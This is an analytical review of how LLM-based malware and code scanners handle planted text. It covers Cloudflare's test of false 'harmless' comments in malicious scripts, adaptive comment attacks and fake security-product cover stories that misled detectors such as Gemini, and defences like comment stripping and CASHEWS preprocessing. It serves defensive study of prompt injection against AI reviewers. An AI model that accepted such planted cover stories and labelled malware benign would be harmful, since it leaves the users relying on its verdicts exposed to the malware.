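Cloudflare (2026) tested how often planted text changes a language model's verdict. It added false claims of safety to 100 scripts it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, then asked seven models to classify them.

### Cloudflare's experiment

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its servers. In March 2026 its researchers found a Worker padded with thousands of lines of multilingual notices telling AI reviewers that the code was standard and harmless. An early test on short excerpts suggested that such notices mostly made the cheaper models more suspicious, so the researchers ran a larger test on whole scripts.

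The tests used 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already blocked. Of these, 52 were for phishing and 35 were proxies or tunnels, which relay other people's internet traffic. A program inserted up to 1,000 comments at random places in each script, and each model had to decide whether the script was malicious. Cloudflare did not name the models, but called three "frontier" (the most capable) and four "non-frontier" (faster and cheaper).

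| Model | Detected with no comments | With 20 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Average | 68.0% | 67.4% | 74.6% |

Twenty comments lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90 to 67 per cent, a fall that is unlikely to be due to chance. The three frontier models detected about as many scripts as before, or slightly more. On average the comments made almost no difference, so an attacker who doesn't know which model a scanner uses might raise the detection rate by adding them.

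Adding 1,000 comments to a script raised detection rates in five of the seven models, and Cloudflare thinks the repetition revealed the attack. The language of the comments also affected detection rates for some models. Non-frontier 3 detected 68 per cent of scripts with 1,000 English comments and 82 per cent with 1,000 Russian ones.

At that volume, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Software that treats a missing verdict as clean would then fail open, as it would with the refusals in JFrog's test.

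The corpus contained no harmless scripts, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. This makes the 90 per cent score hard to interpret. The model with that score could read at most 376 KB of a script, the lowest limit of the seven models, although 46 of the scripts were larger than 500 KB. It may have been able to recognise abuse from a fragment, or prone to labelling any script malicious.

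Some misses may also reflect different definitions of abuse, since a proxy is not malware in the usual sense. Cloudflare recommends asking a model specific questions, such as whether a script is a proxy, instead of whether it is abusive.

Cloudflare's overall averages may also include a model that is missing from the table. Testing 23 variants of 100 scripts on seven models takes 16,100 calls, but Cloudflare reports 18,400, the number needed for eight models.

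### Whether comments or file size lowered detection

Cloudflare claims that comments reduce detection most when they make up less than 1 per cent of a file. In that group the models detected 53.3 per cent of scripts, compared with 67.3 per cent of the unaltered ones. This is a fall of about a fifth, although Techzine reported that detection "nearly halves". When comments made up more than half of the file, detection reached 98.9 per cent.

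The trouble is that the share depends on the size of the script as well as the number of comments. Suppose each comment is 200 characters long (an invented figure). Twenty of them add 4 KB, which is about 7 per cent of a script that was 50 KB before, but only 0.1 per cent of a 4 MB script. The group below 1 per cent therefore probably contains a disproportionate number of large scripts, and the models did badly on those even without comments:

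| Size of script | Scripts | Detected with no comments | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Weighting each rate by the number of scripts shows what comments do when the mix of sizes stays the same:

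- **No comments:** 0.36 × 94.1 + 0.18 × 100 + 0.03 × 70.8 + 0.10 × 70.0 + 0.33 × 17.6 = 66.8 per cent
- **One comment:** 0.36 × 93.7 + 0.18 × 100 + 0.03 × 65.2 + 0.10 × 69.6 + 0.33 × 13.6 = 65.1 per cent
- **Twenty comments:** 0.36 × 99.0 + 0.18 × 100 + 0.03 × 63.6 + 0.10 × 72.5 + 0.33 × 12.3 = 66.9 per cent

The first result is close to Cloudflare's own 67.3 per cent, which suggests the method is sound. The other two show almost no effect, so most of the apparent fall to 53.3 per cent may be due to file size.

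A moderate difference in script sizes could produce that figure even if comments had no effect. The models detected 91.0 per cent of the scripts without comments below 3 MB and 17.6 per cent of those above 3 MB. At those rates, a group would have a detection rate of 53.3 per cent if about 51 per cent of its results came from the larger scripts, which make up 33 per cent of the corpus.

File size probably explains much of the 98.9 per cent too. Comments can make up half of a file only if the script is fairly small, and the models already detected 96.1 per cent of scripts below 500 KB without any comments.

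Sparse comments may still reduce detection. The published rates are averages over all the models, and the calculation covers only the cases of one and 20 comments, although a large script can hold many more and still be less than 1 per cent comments. In scripts above 3 MB, detection fell from 17.6 to 12.3 per cent with 20 comments. Cloudflare's report does not compare each script with its own unaltered version at each comment share, which would be necessary to separate the two effects.

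The effect of size itself is much clearer. A language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. The largest context window in the experiment was 2.8 MB, so no model read any of the 33 largest scripts in full. Cloudflare's researchers believe that harmless library code also distracts a model even when the whole script fits, but the results for these 33 scripts cannot separate the effect of distraction from that of missing text.

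Attackers already use large files. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 attack on an npm package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads. The attackers stored their program as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers, which made the file 4.5 MB long, and scanners often skip such files. Web application firewalls have the same weakness when they inspect only the beginning of a long request.

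### Fixed comments and tailored ones

Cloudflare did not adapt its comments in response to the models' answers. Two papers on AI code reviewers suggest that adapting them matters a great deal, although both tested whether comments could hide security flaws, which is a different task from recognising malware.

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs with one flaw each and gave them to eight models. Some versions had comments claiming, for instance, that a security team had approved the code. These comments changed detection rates by at most about 5 percentage points in either direction, and no change was statistically significant.

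In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) let an attacking model read each detector's explanation and rewrite its comments in the code to rebut it, for up to five rounds. They tested four research detectors on 125 functions with a common memory error. Each detector missed 91 to 100 per cent of the errors it had found in the uncommented code. A single fixed comment hid only 3 to 17 per cent.

The detectors used small or older models, so these numbers may not apply to the best current ones. The attack also counted as a success if any one of ten styles of comment worked. Still, the contrast fits Cohen's point from 1987 that an attacker can evade any particular scanner, and it gives operators a reason not to show strangers a model's reasoning. Telling the detectors to distrust all comments helped little with three of the four, and the attack still succeeded in 42 to 99 per cent of cases.

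#### False cover stories in malware

Another paper, also called *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), tested models on malware. It gave them a summary of each program's contents, including any text found inside it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs, and the researchers then added text to those 35 without changing what the programs did.

Direct instructions to call the file safe never worked on Gemini. When a cover story presented the program as part of a legitimate security product, Gemini called 30 of the 35 programs benign. Security products watch what people do on a computer, as spyware does, so the story gave an innocent explanation for the suspicious features.

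The same story never made GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7 return a benign verdict, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the 35 files as less than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way. The files were chosen by Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models may already have rated some of them as less than malicious before the attack. The story was also less effective on 40 Linux programs, whose behaviour it fitted less well. Gemini rated 16 of those benign, and the other two models rated none of them benign.

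Gemini received the suspicious evidence in the files but accepted the attacker's explanation of it, so making the scanner's parser match the target's would not prevent this kind of bypass. In a repeat of the test, a prompt warning Gemini that text inside a file may be false cut the benign verdicts from 29 to 15 of 35. Choi and colleagues tested no harmless files, so they could not measure how many false alarms the warning would cause. They recommend that conventional software check what it can, such as the publisher's digital signature, and give the model those results separately from the claims in the file.

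The added text also affected Microsoft Defender, a conventional scanner. Defender detected 39 of the 50 original programs but missed ten of those 39 after the text was added, probably because the additions changed features that its signatures relied on.

### What models can recognise

Language models can often work out what code does when no signature exists for it. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) tested them on JavaScript that had been obfuscated, or made deliberately hard to read. The models produced more readable versions than earlier tools did.

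*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured a more specific skill, finding the web addresses and file locations used by 634 malicious scripts. Defenders can then block or search for these addresses and locations. The best models found up to 91.7 per cent of those written plainly in the script, but only 31 to 46 per cent of those that the script assembled through its own logic. Models also did worse on longer scripts. Even so, the leading models did much better than tools that search only for text resembling an address.

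Tests that include harmless files better show how models would perform as scanners. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used 4,884 files from npm packages, half of them malicious. Without special preparation of the files, three models in two scanners missed 7 to 12 per cent of the malicious files and wrongly flagged at most 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Most of the researchers work for Socket, which sells such a scanner, but the numbers include the scanners' failures on large files.

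*MalTotal* (2026) compared a model-based scanner with two conventional tools on code in several programming languages. It rated each by its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious code a scanner finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The model-based scanner scored 92.5 per cent, and the conventional tools scored 47.8 and 32.4 per cent. However, the model-based scanner sometimes flagged harmless code that performed risky operations.

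Results vary widely with the task. Microsoft's *Project Ire* describes a system that takes a program apart and links every claim in its verdict to evidence from the program, so that an analyst can check the reasoning. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the system found 83 per cent of malicious Windows drivers (programs that control hardware) and flagged 2 per cent of harmless ones. In a harder test covered by SiliconANGLE (2025), it found 26 per cent of the malware and flagged 4 per cent of the harmless files.

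In that harder test, 89 per cent of the alarms were correct, but only because roughly half of the files were malicious. If a company received 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious, a system with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch 26 of the malicious files and wrongly flag 396 harmless ones. Only about 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

False alarms can be far more common when models look for security flaws. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), general-purpose models wrongly flagged 15 to 46 per cent of the code samples without flaws. The paper argues for specialised models, and its own wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent.

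### Preparing code for the model

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads a script, but did not report testing this. Thornton tested it and advises against it, because one weaker model's detection rate fell from 93 to 89 per cent. This is weak evidence that removing comments harms detection, since the model also scored 89 per cent on the versions that never had comments, and a difference of that size was not statistically significant.

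Wu and Nita-Rotaru used a separate model to delete only the comments that it could not verify from the visible code, and fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks then succeeded. However, the attacker could not revise its comments to get past this filter. The filter is also a language model reading hostile text, so a tailored comment might mislead it too.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built CASHEWS, a tool that prepares JavaScript files in four steps:

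1. It decodes hidden text and code where it can.
2. It separates the parts of a file that combines many smaller programs.
3. It removes code that seems to have no influence on sensitive operations, such as sending data over the internet.
4. It shortens long names and long stretches of text or numbers.

Decoding alone can change a model's verdict. One model classified an obfuscated package as a probably legitimate advertising library. After CASHEWS decoded the package, the same model detected that it sent licence credentials and details of the computer to an outside address.

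The main test used the 512 largest files, of which 166 were malicious. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash with a single prompt. If a prepared file was still too long, the last version sent only the three parts with the most sensitive operations. A file that the model could not read counted as harmless, as it would with a scanner that fails open.

| Version of the file | Files the model could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
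|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Prepared by CASHEWS | 78.5% | 24.1% | 0.3% |
| Prepared, with three parts if still too long | 100.0% | 15.7% | 0.9% |

Preparation reduced the number of missed malicious files from about 57 to 26, but added about three false alarms among 346 harmless files. It helped much less on ordinary files. Across all 4,884 files, one scanner using GPT-5 nano missed 10.5 per cent of the malicious files in their original form and 14.4 per cent after preparation. An operator would do better to prepare only large files.

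#### New discrepancies

A tool that rewrites a file before the model reads it can create a discrepancy between what the model reads and what the target runs. HTTP-Normalizer avoids this by sending its version to the application as well. CASHEWS gives its version only to the model while the target runs the original, so malicious code that CASHEWS removes by mistake can still do harm without the model having seen it.

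Noirot Ferrand and colleagues acknowledge several ways the tool could leave out malicious code. It may fail to recognise a sensitive operation and remove the code that leads to it. It shortens long text by cutting out the middle, which could contain a malicious program. When it sent only the three highest-ranked parts of a file, the malicious part sometimes ranked fourth and was left out. The tool keeps the original code when its analysis seems unreliable, but an attacker who knows the rules for this could look for cases they miss.

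Even removing comments requires a parser that ends each comment where the target does. If the parser treats malicious code as a comment, it deletes that code before the model receives it, much as an unclosed comment could hide an SQL injection from a firewall.

CASHEWS also has to run small pieces of a suspect file to decode some kinds of hidden text. It does this in a sandbox with limits on time and memory, a precaution that FireEye's appliance lacked. A model that only reads text and returns a verdict does not run the attacker's code. Running code to decode hidden text catches more malware but brings back some of the risk of takeover.
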